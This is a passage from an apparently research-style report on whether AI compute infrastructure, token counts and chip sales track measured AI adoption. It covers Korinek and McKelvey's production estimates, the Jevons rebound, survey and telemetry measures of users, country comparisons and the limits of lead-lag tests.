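Developers have commercial reasons to keep such figures private. Chan and colleagues rate the compute metric as highly sensitive because it would show competitors how much compute a company has and how productively its researchers use it. Many leading developers stopped publishing even their pre-training compute in 2024. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that companies report confidentially to governments, which could publish totals for the whole industry. These totals would be enough to follow diffusion if they included the cloud companies and if every company distinguished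 internal from outside use in the same way.

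## How much AI use can one unit of compute support?

Even a forecaster who knew exactly how much compute was serving users would need one more number to predict AI use:

AI use = compute serving users × use per unit of compute

The output from each unit of compute may be growing faster than the amount of compute. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that American AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. Their figures imply that each unit of compute used for inference produced about 12 times as much output as a year earlier, adjusted for quality. The tripling is fairly easy to defend, but the factor of 12 depends on several assumptions that are hard to check.

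### From electricity to AI output

Korinek and McKelvey start their calculation with electricity because, for a given mix of chips, computing rises in proportion to the power the chips use. They take projections of electricity use that other analysts made in 2024, estimate the mix of chips in AI datacenters, and use each chip's rated power to calculate how many hours the chips could run. The mix matters because newer chips do more computing with the same electricity.

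Korinek and McKelvey then convert chip-hours into dollars by multiplying them by an hourly rent. They use the lowest contract price they found for each type of chip and hold it constant over time. Companies that own their chips pay no rent, so much of this "spending" is imputed, like the rent that national accounts assign to homeowners. The total for 2025 is $219 billion, or about $2.34 per H100e-hour if the chips ran all year, compared with $3.03 in 2024. Since each chip's rent is fixed, the whole fall comes from the switch to newer chips that do more computing per dollar, which is also why compute grew faster than spending.

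The last step adjusts for quality, using separate methods for inference and training. Korinek and McKelvey assume that each takes half of all compute.

For inference they use prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many companies' models. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, collected these prices and grouped the models by benchmark score. Korinek and McKelvey follow the cheapest model in each group from month to month. A new top group enters their index only in the month after it appears, so the launch of an expensive new model doesn't move the index by itself. Within groups, prices fell about 97% a year, which means that a dollar bought about 35 times as many tokens. But models' answers to benchmark questions also became about 2.2 times as long each year, so each answer used more tokens. The price of an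 answer of a given quality therefore fell about 16-fold:

35 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 16

Spending on inference rose 2.42-fold, like total spending, so quality-adjusted output rose about 39-fold:

2.42 × 16 ≈ 39

For training, algorithmic progress makes the same compute go further each year, by a factor of a little under three according to an older estimate. This factor multiplies the 3.1-fold growth in physical compute.

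| United States, 2025 | Growth | As a multiple of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI compute | 142% | 2.4 |
| Physical compute (H100e) | 214% | 3.1 |
| Quality-adjusted inference | 3,754% | 38.5 |
| Quality-adjusted training | 788% | 8.9 |
| Quality-adjusted AI production | 2,271% | 23.7 |

The final row is the plain average of the two rows above it. Dividing the 38.5-fold growth in inference by the 3.1-fold growth in compute gives the 12-fold gain per unit of compute. *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026), a policy brief on the same work, ranks algorithmic progress as the largest source of growth, ahead of new datacenters and better chips.

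### Testing the 2,271% estimate

The compute figures for 2025 are partly a forecast, because the electricity projections date from 2024. Korinek and McKelvey checked them against Epoch AI's data on worldwide chip sales and consider the two methods consistent after allowing for the difference in geography. Growth in spending was fairly close in 2025, at 166% worldwide and 142% in the United States, but far apart in 2024, at 291% and 145%.

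The estimated amount of compute also looks high. Korinek and McKelvey put American compute in 2025 at 10.7 million H100e, but Epoch AI's sales figures and installation delays imply that only about 7 to 9 million were running worldwide on average that year. Their estimate would fit the end of the year better. If the estimates for both years are too high by the same proportion, the growth rate would be unchanged.

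Assuming an even split of spending between training and inference has only a modest effect on estimated total growth. If inference took a third of spending in both years, production grew about 19-fold, and if it took two-thirds, about 29-fold. A change in the split during the year would affect growth in inference output more. If inference's share rose from a third to a half, as may have happened at OpenAI, its output grew about 58-fold instead of 39-fold. The total also depends on the averaging method, and would be about 18.5-fold with a Fisher index, the type of formula statisticians use for GDP.

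Much more depends on the price data. Korinek and McKelvey measure spending by what compute costs and deflate it by what customers pay, which works only if suppliers' profit margins stay stable. If a supplier charged twice its costs at the start of the year and 1.25 times its costs at the end, a 16-fold fall in price would reflect only a 10-fold fall in cost, and output would have grown 24-fold. The Toulouse School of Economics paper *How should AI be priced?* argues that AI developers' simple per-token prices suggest they are putting adoption ahead of short-term profit. That is a reason to expect thin margins, but thin margins would distort the estimate only if they were also shrinking. Korinek and McKelvey say that AI companies' margins on inference appear to be positive but modest, which is consistent with stability, though they concede that they have little information on margins.

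Different price series also show very different declines. According to Toulouse School of Economics, the price of models as capable as GPT-4 fell by about 90% in their first 16 months on the market, or 5.6-fold a year. Demirer and colleagues found a roughly thousandfold fall over two years, or 32-fold a year. The periods differ, and the slower series probably tracks the leading developers' own prices, while the faster one uses the lowest price from any supplier of a comparable model. If prices had fallen only 5.6-fold in 2025, the same calculation would have given sixfold growth in inference output instead of 39-fold.

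Few customers buy the cheapest model. Demirer and colleagues found that the average price paid per token stayed roughly flat in 2025, at about $1 per million input tokens and $2 to $4 per million output tokens. Customers mostly moved to better models instead of paying less for the old ones. A company that did this may have gained a great deal, but whether it gained as much as the price index implies depends on whether higher benchmark scores are worth money to it. A company that uses AI to correct spelling in emails, for example, gains little from a model that can also solve graduate-level physics problems.

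The OpenRouter data are also unrepresentative of the whole economy. Nagle and Yue (2025) estimate that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of all language model inference, and nearly half of its recent tokens were for programming. Its customers are mostly app developers, who can switch models more easily than a bank or a hospital.

The method's most serious problem for studying diffusion is that it infers output from electricity, so its estimate doesn't change if an office worker deletes half the reports an AI tool writes.

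Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge most of this. They describe their results as a measure of potential and say that production statistics can't show whether or when use will become widespread. A separate review, *Measuring the AI Economy Before GDP Can See It*, likewise treats the growth rates as signals of productive capacity. Korinek and McKelvey defend starting from compute because it captures free services, which revenue figures miss. They also argue that growth would still be extraordinary if they had somewhat overstated the quality gains. Halving the 16-fold price fall would leave 19-fold growth in inference. But someone who doesn't count benchmark gains at all is left with the 3.1-fold growth in physical compute, which was already visible in chip sales.

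Korinek and McKelvey also explain why such growth can be nearly invisible in GDP. Prices fall almost as fast as quality-adjusted output rises, so spending grows only moderately, as happened with computer chips for decades. Official statisticians treat a quality-adjusted price fall of 20–30% a year as exceptional, while this index falls 94%. As an upper bound, Korinek and McKelvey calculate that US GDP growth in 2025 would have been 4 percentage points higher if all the quality gains had passed directly into final products, but they don't claim that this happened.

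### Token counts

Token counts track use more closely because they record work that models have done. Google publishes a count of the tokens its models process for customers who connect their own software directly to them. Alphabet's *2025 Q3 Earnings Call* (2025) put it at 7 billion tokens a minute. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it then passed 10 billion, 16 billion and 22 billion in successive quarters and reached nearly 32 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The count therefore grew about 4.6-fold in a year, to 46 trillion tokens a day. Demirer and colleagues cite 100 trillion tokens for Microsoft's equivalent service in the whole second quarter of 2025, an amount Google's customers now use in just over two days.

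Monthly users of Google's Gemini app rose by 54% over the same year. Google's token total therefore grew much faster than the app's users, though the two figures cover different products. The token total alone can't show how much of its growth came from new customers.

Token counts can grow faster than useful work, partly because answers get longer. If answers to Google's customers lengthened as fast as benchmark answers, 2.2-fold a year, the number of requests would have grown only about 2.1-fold (4.6 ÷ 2.2). Benchmark questions are harder than most everyday requests, so requests probably grew by more than that.

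Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and users often see little or none of it. A model that reasons for 3,000 tokens and then gives a 300-token answer generates 11 times as many tokens as one that gives the same answer without reasoning first. The reasoning may make the answer more reliable, but it doesn't increase the number of answers the user gets.

A coding agent can use far more tokens than a chatbot. Suppose an agent takes 20 steps to fix a bug, and at each step it rereads 50,000 tokens of code and writes 500. It reads 1 million tokens and writes 10,000 to complete the task, while a short exchange with a chatbot might need 500 in total. A programmer who switches from the chatbot to the agent for one such task could therefore add as much to the token count as about 2,000 people who each ask the chatbot one question.

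However, most of the agent's tokens are cheap. Suppliers charge a median of three times as much for a token the model writes as for one it reads. They charge least for cached text, which the model has already processed and can reuse. A total token count is a poor guide to compute as well as to the number of users.

Token counts can also understate progress. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026), in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, note that a more capable model may cost more per token but need fewer tokens for each task. If a new model fixes the same bug with 200,000 tokens instead of 1 million, the count falls by 80% even though the programmer gets the same result. A count of completed tasks would avoid this problem, but companies would first have to agree on what a task is. They could more easily publish separate totals for text read, text written, reasoning and cached text, along with the number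 of active customers.

### How capability spreads without new datacenters

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute is needed to reach a given level of AI performance. When it improves, more developers can build a model of that level with the chips they already have. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown describe this with a simple chain. Money buys computing operations, at a rate that depends on hardware, and the operations produce a model's performance, at a rate that depends on algorithms:

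performance = f(algorithms) applied to f(hardware) applied to investment

An improvement in either function lowers the cost of a given level of performance (the access effect) and improves the model that a given budget can buy (the performance effect). As an example of the access effect, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Suppose algorithms alone make training six times as efficient every year, and the best model today costs $600 million to train. A developer with $100 million can match that model a year from now, and one with $17 million can match it in two years. But a developer that still has $600 million can train a model in one year that would cost $3.6 billion today, and in two years one that would cost $21.6 billion today. In practice, the leader can pull further ahead because large developers have increased their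 budgets faster than others and keep some discoveries secret.

The leader's advantage shrinks when a task has a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a larger budget can hardly improve them. Many uses of language models may be nearing a similar practical limit. Demirer and colleagues found that in late 2025, programmers on OpenRouter chose models averaging 0.51 on a combined benchmark index, while customers who wanted translations chose models averaging 0.32. The best available model scored above 0.7. For uses like translation, cheap models can spread widely while the largest datacenters are used for other work.

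*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) also gives a central estimate of sixfold a year for algorithmic progress. The study combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. To separate the effect of algorithms from that of compute, it first compared models within each family of Meta's Llama models. Models in the same family share algorithms and data, so differences in their ability mostly reflect compute. The study then counted any improvement among the best models over time that extra compute didn't explain as algorithmic progress.

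The estimate is very uncertain. The central values for the three Llama families are fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold, and the full range is from no improvement to 50-fold. Korinek and McKelvey used the older figure of about threefold for training. Replacing it with sixfold would raise their estimate of growth in total AI production from about 24-fold to 29-fold.

Ho and colleagues also estimate that algorithms alone would improve the best models by about 0.3 points a year on their scale, a little over half of the actual recent improvement of 0.55 points. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gives algorithms a larger role. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations. About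 20,000 H100s could do that much computing in five months at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. That many chips is less than 0.2% of the AI chips running worldwide at the end of 2025. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need it for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

A company can also skip training by downloading an open-weight model. Only the original developer pays for the training run, and any company with enough chips can then offer the model to customers. OpenRouter listed 27 companies selling inference in late 2024 and 90 a year later, mostly because of new suppliers of open-weight models. Demirer and colleagues found that these models cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores.

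In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees reported that American startups and large firms were using Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customize. The chairs, who consider this a security risk, named Airbnb, DoorDash and the company behind the coding tool Cursor. Once a Chinese developer has trained a model, many American firms can use it without another training run in either country. Chip exports to China and spending on American datacenters are therefore poor guides to this kind of spread.

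Revenue is also a poor guide to AI use. According to Nagle and Yue, closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's monthly tokens on average, at about six times the price of open ones. If open models cost $1 per million tokens and closed ones $6, 100 million tokens split in that proportion would bring in $480 from closed models and $20 from open ones. Open models would account for 20% of use but only 4% of revenue. A firm that switches from a closed model to an open one could therefore lower AI revenue even as it increases its use of AI.

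That 20% share also shows the limits of this route. Most customers keep paying several times more for closed models, perhaps because open ones are worse in ways that benchmarks miss, or because buyers worry about privacy and support. Users of an open-weight model don't have to train it, but running it on rented chips still uses datacenter compute.

Models that run on personal devices don't use datacenters for inference either. Suppose 100 million people each run a model on a laptop for an hour a day, and this adds 40 watts to what the laptop draws. Together they would use 4 gigawatt-hours a day, an average of about 170 megawatts, which is less than many single datacenters use. The electricity would appear on household bills, and the laptops' processors would not count toward the world's stock of H100e. Korinek and McKelvey's method would miss this use because it starts with the electricity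 used by datacenters.

Laptops and phones have far less memory than servers, so on-device models have to be small and are best suited to undemanding tasks such as transcription or short summaries. As algorithms improve, though, the same device can run a more capable model each year. This is the performance effect with the hardware held fixed, and it requires no sales by AI chip designers or cloud companies.

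### When cheaper AI needs more compute

If each task needs a tenth of the compute, the same amount of AI use needs only a tenth of the chips. But a lower price also encourages more use, so total demand for compute can end up higher. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, or a strong rebound effect. Investors had to consider it in January 2025, when a cheap and capable model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek led many of them to sell chip stocks.

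The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose an improvement cuts both the price and the compute per task by a factor of f, and the elasticity is e. Then:

growth in use = f^e

growth in compute = f^(e − 1)

The table shows the result of a tenfold improvement.

| Elasticity | AI use | Compute needed |
|---|---|---|
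| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much | 0.32 times as much |
| 1 | 10 times as much | Unchanged |
| 1.1 | 12.6 times as much | 1.26 times as much |
| 1.5 | 32 times as much | 3.2 times as much |

AI use grows in every row, but compute grows only if the elasticity is above 1. Demand for chips could therefore fall while AI spreads rapidly.

A publisher that translates 1,000 books a year won't translate 10,000 just because the price has dropped, so its compute use will fall. A firm with a fixed AI budget has an elasticity of exactly 1, so if the price falls tenfold, it does ten times as much with the same number of chips. A call center might pay $1 per call to have AI review 1% of its 100,000 monthly calls, for $1,000 in total. If the price drops to 10 cents and it decides to review all of them, it will spend $10,000 and need ten times as much compute. New uses like this are the main reason to expect a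 large rebound.

The best direct estimates are that a 1% lower price goes with roughly 1% more token use. Demirer and colleagues compared suppliers that offered the same open-weight model at different prices, and found that a 1% lower price went with about 1.1% more tokens (1.08% and 1.11% in the two main versions of their calculation). Better models are both more expensive and more popular, so demand looks less sensitive to price when the comparison mixes different models. Without holding the model fixed, the estimate was only 0.55%.

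Even so, the estimate can't settle the question. Its margin of error runs from about 0.7 to 1.5, so a tenfold improvement could halve demand for compute or more than triple it. The estimate also includes customers who switch suppliers. A supplier that cuts its price mostly attracts customers from its rivals, which doesn't raise total demand. Some of the response may come from OpenRouter's software, which often chooses the supplier for customers, partly by price. Demirer and colleagues conclude that total demand is less sensitive to price than their estimates suggest and that a Jevons effect is unlikely in the short run. They leave the long run open because firms may take years to decide how to use AI.

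Estimating the elasticity from Korinek and McKelvey's figures is circular, because they derived inference output by dividing spending by the price index. Their figures seem to imply a higher elasticity, about 1.3, if the 16-fold fall in prices caused the 38.5-fold rise in output. But any rise in spending would produce an elasticity above 1, whatever caused it. Spending on AI also rose for reasons other than price, including new abilities, investors' money and developers' own research budgets.

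A chip shortage makes the rebound harder to observe because it hides changes in demand. An efficiency gain can reduce the compute customers want and still leave every chip busy, because suppliers can serve more requests with the same chips.

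## Do infrastructure measures match measured AI adoption?

Several organizations now measure AI use directly, so forecasters can compare growth in infrastructure and adoption without estimating the steps in between. But recent estimates of US adoption range from about 25% to 62%, partly because some are for businesses and others are for individuals.

### How surveys, payments and telemetry count users

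Every two weeks the US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to 200,000 businesses. Willison (2026) explains in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that the Bureau rotates through a sample of 1.2 million, so each business answers once every twelve weeks. Consecutive readings therefore describe different businesses, and a small change between them may be noise. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo charted these data under a title about AI adoption trending down at large companies. Willison's updated chart shows that the decline didn't last, with use rising through 2026 to 40.7% in October among businesses with at least 250 employees. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) puts the latest figure for all businesses at a quarter.

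The survey's wording has been a bigger problem than its noise. Until October 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services", according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms*. A business that used AI only in its finance department could truthfully answer no. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* adds that a software company might not know how to answer. In November, the Bureau began asking about use in any business function, and measured adoption nearly doubled to 18%. The St. Louis Fed attributes most of the disagreement between surveys of firms to such differences in measurement.

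Ramp, which issues company payment cards, tracks AI adoption through what businesses buy. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) says Ramp's index covers more than 85,000 US businesses and counts any that paid for an AI product during the month. Unlike survey answers, payments don't depend on how anyone understands a question, but they miss free tools, and a firm with one $20 subscription counts as much as a firm that pays for every employee. In September 2026, the index counted more than half of Ramp's customers as adopters. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) describes this as more than half of all businesses, but Ramp's customers probably adopt software earlier than most.

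Surveys that include many large companies give the highest figures. In the consulting firm McKinsey's 2026 survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organization regularly used AI in at least one business function. Benaich notes that 36% of the 1,719 respondents worked at organizations with revenue above $1 billion. Firm size also matters in the Census data, where Bonney and colleagues found that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, but 32% after weighting each firm by its employment. The weighted figure is better to compare with compute, because a firm with 10,000 employees can use far more compute than a firm with ten.

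Gallup, the polling company, surveys employees instead of firms. Its *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) counts employees as AI users if they use AI at work at least a few times a year, which is a low threshold.

Microsoft's user share covers 147 economies, far more than any of the surveys. It starts with data from Windows computers whose owners have agreed to share them:

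user share ≈ (share of Windows users who use AI) × (share of people with a computer) × (adjustment for phones)

Misra and colleagues concede that the second and third steps rest on assumptions they can't easily check. One is that people divide their AI use between phones and computers as they do the rest of their internet use. They also adjust the estimate where few users share their data, as in parts of Europe, by blending the country's own figure with the world average. If users in one country share data half as often as the global average, and 40% of those who share it use AI compared with 20% worldwide, the blended figure is 30%, which makes the country look more typical than its data suggest. The measure counts visits to a list of AI products, such as ChatGPT and Claude, so it probably misses AI built into other software.

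The latest edition of Microsoft's report puts the world's user share at 18.8% for the second quarter of 2026, according to Nam (2026), in *[Graphic News] S. Korea ranks 12th in global AI adoption*. That is roughly 1 billion of the about 5.3 billion people aged 15 to 64. But OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026), few of whom can be in China, where the company doesn't offer ChatGPT. OpenAI's total includes people over 64 and may count anyone with two accounts twice. Even so, Microsoft's figure is probably too low, perhaps because it misses people who use AI only on their phones.

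Developers' own counts avoid this extrapolation, but each company picks its own definition. OpenAI reports weekly users and Google reports monthly users of its Gemini app. Adding the two would count many people twice.

| Measure | What counts as adoption | Latest US figure |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | A business used AI in any function in the past two weeks | About 25%, late 2026 |
| Microsoft | A person aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product | 33.0%, second quarter of 2026 |
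| Gallup | An employee uses AI at work at least a few times a year | 53%, third quarter of 2026 |
| Ramp | A Ramp customer paid for AI during the month | 55.9%, September 2026 |
| Stanford Digital Economy Lab | A person reports using AI | 62%, May 2026 |

A forecaster can compare an infrastructure measure against any of these adoption measures, as long as they use the same one throughout. Switching measures can double or halve apparent adoption even when actual use hasn't changed.

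### Countries with the most compute don't have the most users

Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) ranked the United States 24th in the world for AI adoption in late 2025 and concluded that leading in infrastructure doesn't by itself bring broad adoption. The country rose to 21st in Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). It was still 21st in the next edition, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The share of Americans using AI rose by 1.7 percentage points in the quarter, though MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) took the unchanged ranking as a stall.

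| Share of people aged 15–64 using AI | Early 2025 | Late 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | 59.4% | 64.0% | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| Singapore | 58.6% | 60.9% | 63.4% | 64.3% |
| South Korea | 25.9% | 30.7% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 26.3% | 28.3% | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% | 18.8% |

About 220 million Americans are of working age, so 33.0% is about 73 million people, or 7% of Microsoft's world total. Yet the United States accounts for 72% of the compute that companies have added worldwide since 2022. If people could use only the compute in their own country, each American user would have over 30 times as much as each user elsewhere. China had at least 195 million AI users by mid-2025, by Misra and colleagues' estimate, against about 58 million in the United States, although China accounts for only about 10% of the added compute.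 (Microsoft has limited data from China, so that comparison is rough.)

The mismatch arises because cloud services cross borders. A request from Dubai can travel to a datacenter in Virginia and back in roughly a fifth of a second, and a chatbot often takes several seconds to write its answer, so few chatbot users would notice the distance. American datacenters also train models that people use everywhere. However, some governments and companies require their data to stay in the country, which ties part of AI use to local datacenters.

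The US ranking may partly reflect how Microsoft measures use. Many Americans own Apple computers, and the estimate assumes that Apple users use AI as often as Windows users do. If Apple users use AI more often, the US estimate is too low. But the true US figure would have to be more than double the estimate to match that of the United Arab Emirates.

National income seems to predict AI use much better than datacenter location does. Misra and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.83 between GDP per capita and user share, where 1 would mean that the two measures rank countries identically. The United States has a lower user share than its income would predict. But part of the correlation comes from the method. Microsoft multiplies each country's AI use by a factor for computer ownership, which is higher in rich countries, so user share would tend to rise with income even if computer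 owners everywhere used AI equally often.

Internet connections also seem to matter more than chips for the number of AI users. Misra and colleagues found that in the 15 economies with the lowest internet access, among those with enough data, the average share of people using AI was 9%. Among people with internet access it was 23%, slightly above the 20% average elsewhere. In Zambia, 12% of the working-age population used AI, compared with 34% of those online. A new datacenter in Zambia would do little for people who are offline. But people already online may be richer and better educated than those who would connect next, so the new connections might not take up AI at the same rate.

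Better or cheaper products can raise measured adoption within months. After DeepSeek released a free chatbot in January 2025, China's user share rose from 8% to 20%, while the American share stayed near 25%. In South Korea the share rose by more than half in a year. Microsoft attributes this to government policy, a craze for AI-generated cartoon images, and big improvements in the models' Korean. On a version of the Korean university entrance exam, GPT-3.5 scored 16, GPT-4o 75 and GPT-5 100. These explanations rest mainly on timing, and Microsoft didn't test them against each other. The growth in Korean users didn't require new datacenters in Korea, since OpenAI could serve them from abroad.

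Microsoft has since published estimates of AI adoption in American states and counties in *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven*. Comparing counties with and without large datacenters would remove most differences in language and law. However, it would be a weak test of the link between infrastructure and adoption, because people can use a chatbot hosted in another county even more easily than one hosted in another country.

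### Compute has tripled while users grew by a quarter

The world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year, and US compute roughly tripled in 2025. Between early 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of people using AI, as measured by Microsoft, rose from 15.1% to 18.8% worldwide and from 26.3% to 33.0% in the United States. Both shares grew by about 25% in roughly a year. At these rates, compute doubles every seven months and the number of users doubles every three years.

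OpenAI's figures show faster growth in users, from over 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025 to 1.2 billion in September 2026, an increase of up to 50%. The share of American businesses using AI rose from 18% to about 25% in a little under a year, a relative increase of about 40%. All of these increases are far smaller than a threefold rise.

Measured business use of AI rose from around 9% in June 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2026) to 25% in late 2026, but more than half of the rise came from a change in the wording of the Census question. A forecaster who overlooked that change would see almost a threefold increase in a year and a half, and could find a much better match between adoption and the infrastructure measures.

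Growth in compute and growth in users can differ because each user can account for more compute:

compute = users × compute per user

3.3 ≈ 1.25 × 2.6

If the number of users grew by OpenAI's 50% instead of Microsoft's 25%, compute per user would have grown 2.2-fold. Use per person may have grown at a different rate, because developers spend much of their compute on research and each unit of compute can now produce more output than it could a year ago. The equation also balances for any two growth rates, so showing that people are using AI more heavily takes separate evidence.

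The gap between infrastructure measures and measured adoption will probably widen, because the share of people using AI can't exceed 100%. In the United Arab Emirates it can grow by at most another 36%. Where nearly everyone already uses AI, additional compute can only go into heavier use, research or services for other countries. In those places, even an infrastructure measure that predicted total use perfectly wouldn't help predict the number of users.

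### Evidence that existing users do more

Software development provides the clearest evidence. Microsoft reports that programmers uploaded changes to GitHub, its site for storing and sharing code, 380 million times in the first quarter of 2026, up 78% in a year. The number of new projects rose by 45%. Programmers usually submit a finished change as a "pull request", and the monthly number linked to AI agents rose 28-fold, from 83,000 in May 2025 to 2.3 million in March 2026.

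The 28-fold figure is large mainly because the starting point was so low. Even at March's pace, agents would create only about 7 million pull requests a quarter, while total uploads rose by 167 million. Agents can account for most of that increase only if each request involved more than a dozen uploads, or if GitHub's data doesn't identify many of the agents at work. The second explanation is plausible, since Microsoft says its count captures only a fraction of AI-assisted work.

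Most of the additional code didn't come from additional professional programmers. US employment of software developers was about 4% higher in March 2026 than a year earlier, though the GitHub figures are worldwide. Either each programmer is producing more, which is more intensive use by existing users, or people with other jobs have begun to write software, which also adds new users, at least for programming. In either case, the number of uploads is a poor measure of value, because an agent can upload ten small corrections to its own mistakes.

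Office workers may be using AI more often too. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Sees Enterprise AI Adoption Accelerate as Copilot Usage Grows* (2026) reports that daily users of Microsoft's Copilot grew more than fivefold. Some of that growth came from companies that bought Copilot for the first time, and some from employees who already had it and began opening it every day.

Other surveys found much lighter use. In Gallup's survey, 16% of employees used AI daily, about three in ten of those who used it at all. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds used AI regularly, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week.

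Infrastructure measures and adoption surveys can both be right if a small group of users accounts for most of the growth. Suppose 100 employees each use 10,000 tokens a day, and five of them start running coding agents that use 1 million each. The office's total rises from 1 million tokens a day to almost 6 million, but a survey would find the same number of users as before, and the typical employee would report the same habits. If every token took the same amount of compute, the office's demand for chips would still rise about sixfold.

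Compute is a poor guide to the typical user's experience of AI, even when it is a good guide to total use. A government that wants to know how many workers need training should look at surveys, while one planning power supplies needs to know about the few employees who run agents.

### Profits and productivity

Economic effects have changed even less than the number of users. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. With 1,719 respondents, chance could move that figure by two or three percentage points, so the true share may have risen slightly, but by far less than compute grew.

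The 37% is the share of companies that report a rise in profit from AI, whether by 0.1% or 10%, so it would be the same if the effect had doubled at every one of them. The result is evidence against the idea that rising AI investment is quickly bringing profits to more firms, but it doesn't show whether those profits are getting larger.

Yotzov and colleagues asked executives more specific questions and found that 69% of firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity at their own firm over the past three years. Most of that period came before coding agents were common. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years, while employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5%. At least one of these employment forecasts will be wrong, which is a reason not to treat either as evidence of what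 AI will do.

A gain of 1.4% over three years is less than half a percentage point a year, which would be hard to detect in national productivity statistics. US productivity growth often varies by more than that from one year to the next, and statisticians revise the figures for years afterward. Korinek and McKelvey found that the effects of using AI barely show in the national accounts. That is consistent with a small benefit, and also with a large one that arrives late, as happened with electric power in factories. Compute growth would look the same in either case, so it can't be used to tell which is happening.

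### What a lead-lag test would need

A lead-lag test is used to check whether changes in one series regularly come before changes in another. Comparing two curves that grow at steady rates can't show this, because shifting such a curve in time only multiplies it by a constant. If compute grows 3.3-fold a year, its level six months ago was 55% of today's, and its level a year ago was 30%. A model in which AI use follows compute by six months will therefore fit as well as one in which it follows by a year, or one in which compute follows use. To estimate the delay, forecasters need periods when the growth rate changed.

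Economists often test for a lead with a method named after Clive Granger. It asks whether the past values of one series improve a forecast that already uses the other series' own past. A simple version for chips and AI use would be:

growth in use = a + b × (last quarter's growth in use) + c × (last quarter's growth in chips) + error

If chips are a useful leading indicator, c should be clearly above zero, and the equation should also predict better in quarters the forecaster didn't use to estimate it.

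The available data cover far too few quarters to test whether chip estimates predict AI use. The old Census question covers eight full quarters, from late 2023 to the third quarter of 2025. That gives seven quarterly changes, and an equation that predicts each change from the previous quarter's values has only six observations to estimate three numbers. Allowing up to two quarters for chips to affect use leaves five observations to estimate five numbers, so the equation would fit perfectly whatever the data were. The new question adds only three full quarters by September 2026. The survey's two-week frequency doesn't help, because the chip estimates are quarterly and partly smoothed.

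Testing the indicator would also require the chip estimates that forecasters had at the time. Epoch AI, for example, sharply cut its count of Amazon's chips after Amazon gave its own total. A test that used the corrected figure would make the indicator look more reliable than it was before the correction.

More years of steady growth would add little evidence, because investors' enthusiasm, better models and falling prices have all raised both chip shipments and AI use. A convincing test would need at least one clear slowdown and recovery in AI use, and preferably several. Comparing many countries can't make up for the missing years, because their users share the same datacenters.

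Even if chip purchases statistically lead AI use, the reason may be that companies forecast demand well and buy chips in advance. At the start of the boom, use grew first. People rushed to use ChatGPT after OpenAI released it in November 2022, and sales of AI computing capacity then grew about sixfold in 2023. The relationship may have changed since, as shortages made use depend more on new capacity. If so, a single equation fitted to the whole period would average the two relationships.

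Unplanned supply disruptions, such as the delays to Nvidia's GB200 racks in early 2025, could provide better evidence. If use grew more slowly at AI developers that depended on those racks than at others, the delay would be a likely cause. This comparison requires usage data for each developer and a record of whose chips arrived late, but companies publish little of either.

Economists have also tested a different leading indicator, firms' own plans. The Census survey asks businesses whether they expect to use AI within six months. At the beginning of 2025 about 9% expected to, and the Federal Reserve found that actual use matched this by the end of June. TechInformed, a technology news site, describes a study covering a longer period, in which use at first fell short of expectations, then exceeded them, and came close to them by late 2025. The results are consistent with businesses learning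 to judge where AI would be useful, but the researchers want a longer series of data before they draw that conclusion.

Later figures give mixed evidence on how well businesses' plans predict AI use. In the winter of 2025–26, those plans implied that 22% of businesses would be using AI within six months. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) shows that use was no higher than 20% by early May, so assuming no change from the winter's 18% would have been about as accurate. Between December and May, expected use ranged from 20% to 23%, and actual use reached about 25% late in the year. The plans were too low, but closer than an assumption of no change. Chip sales would be worth using for this purpose only if they predicted AI use better than both businesses' plans and an assumption of no change.

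## When have infrastructure signals misled?

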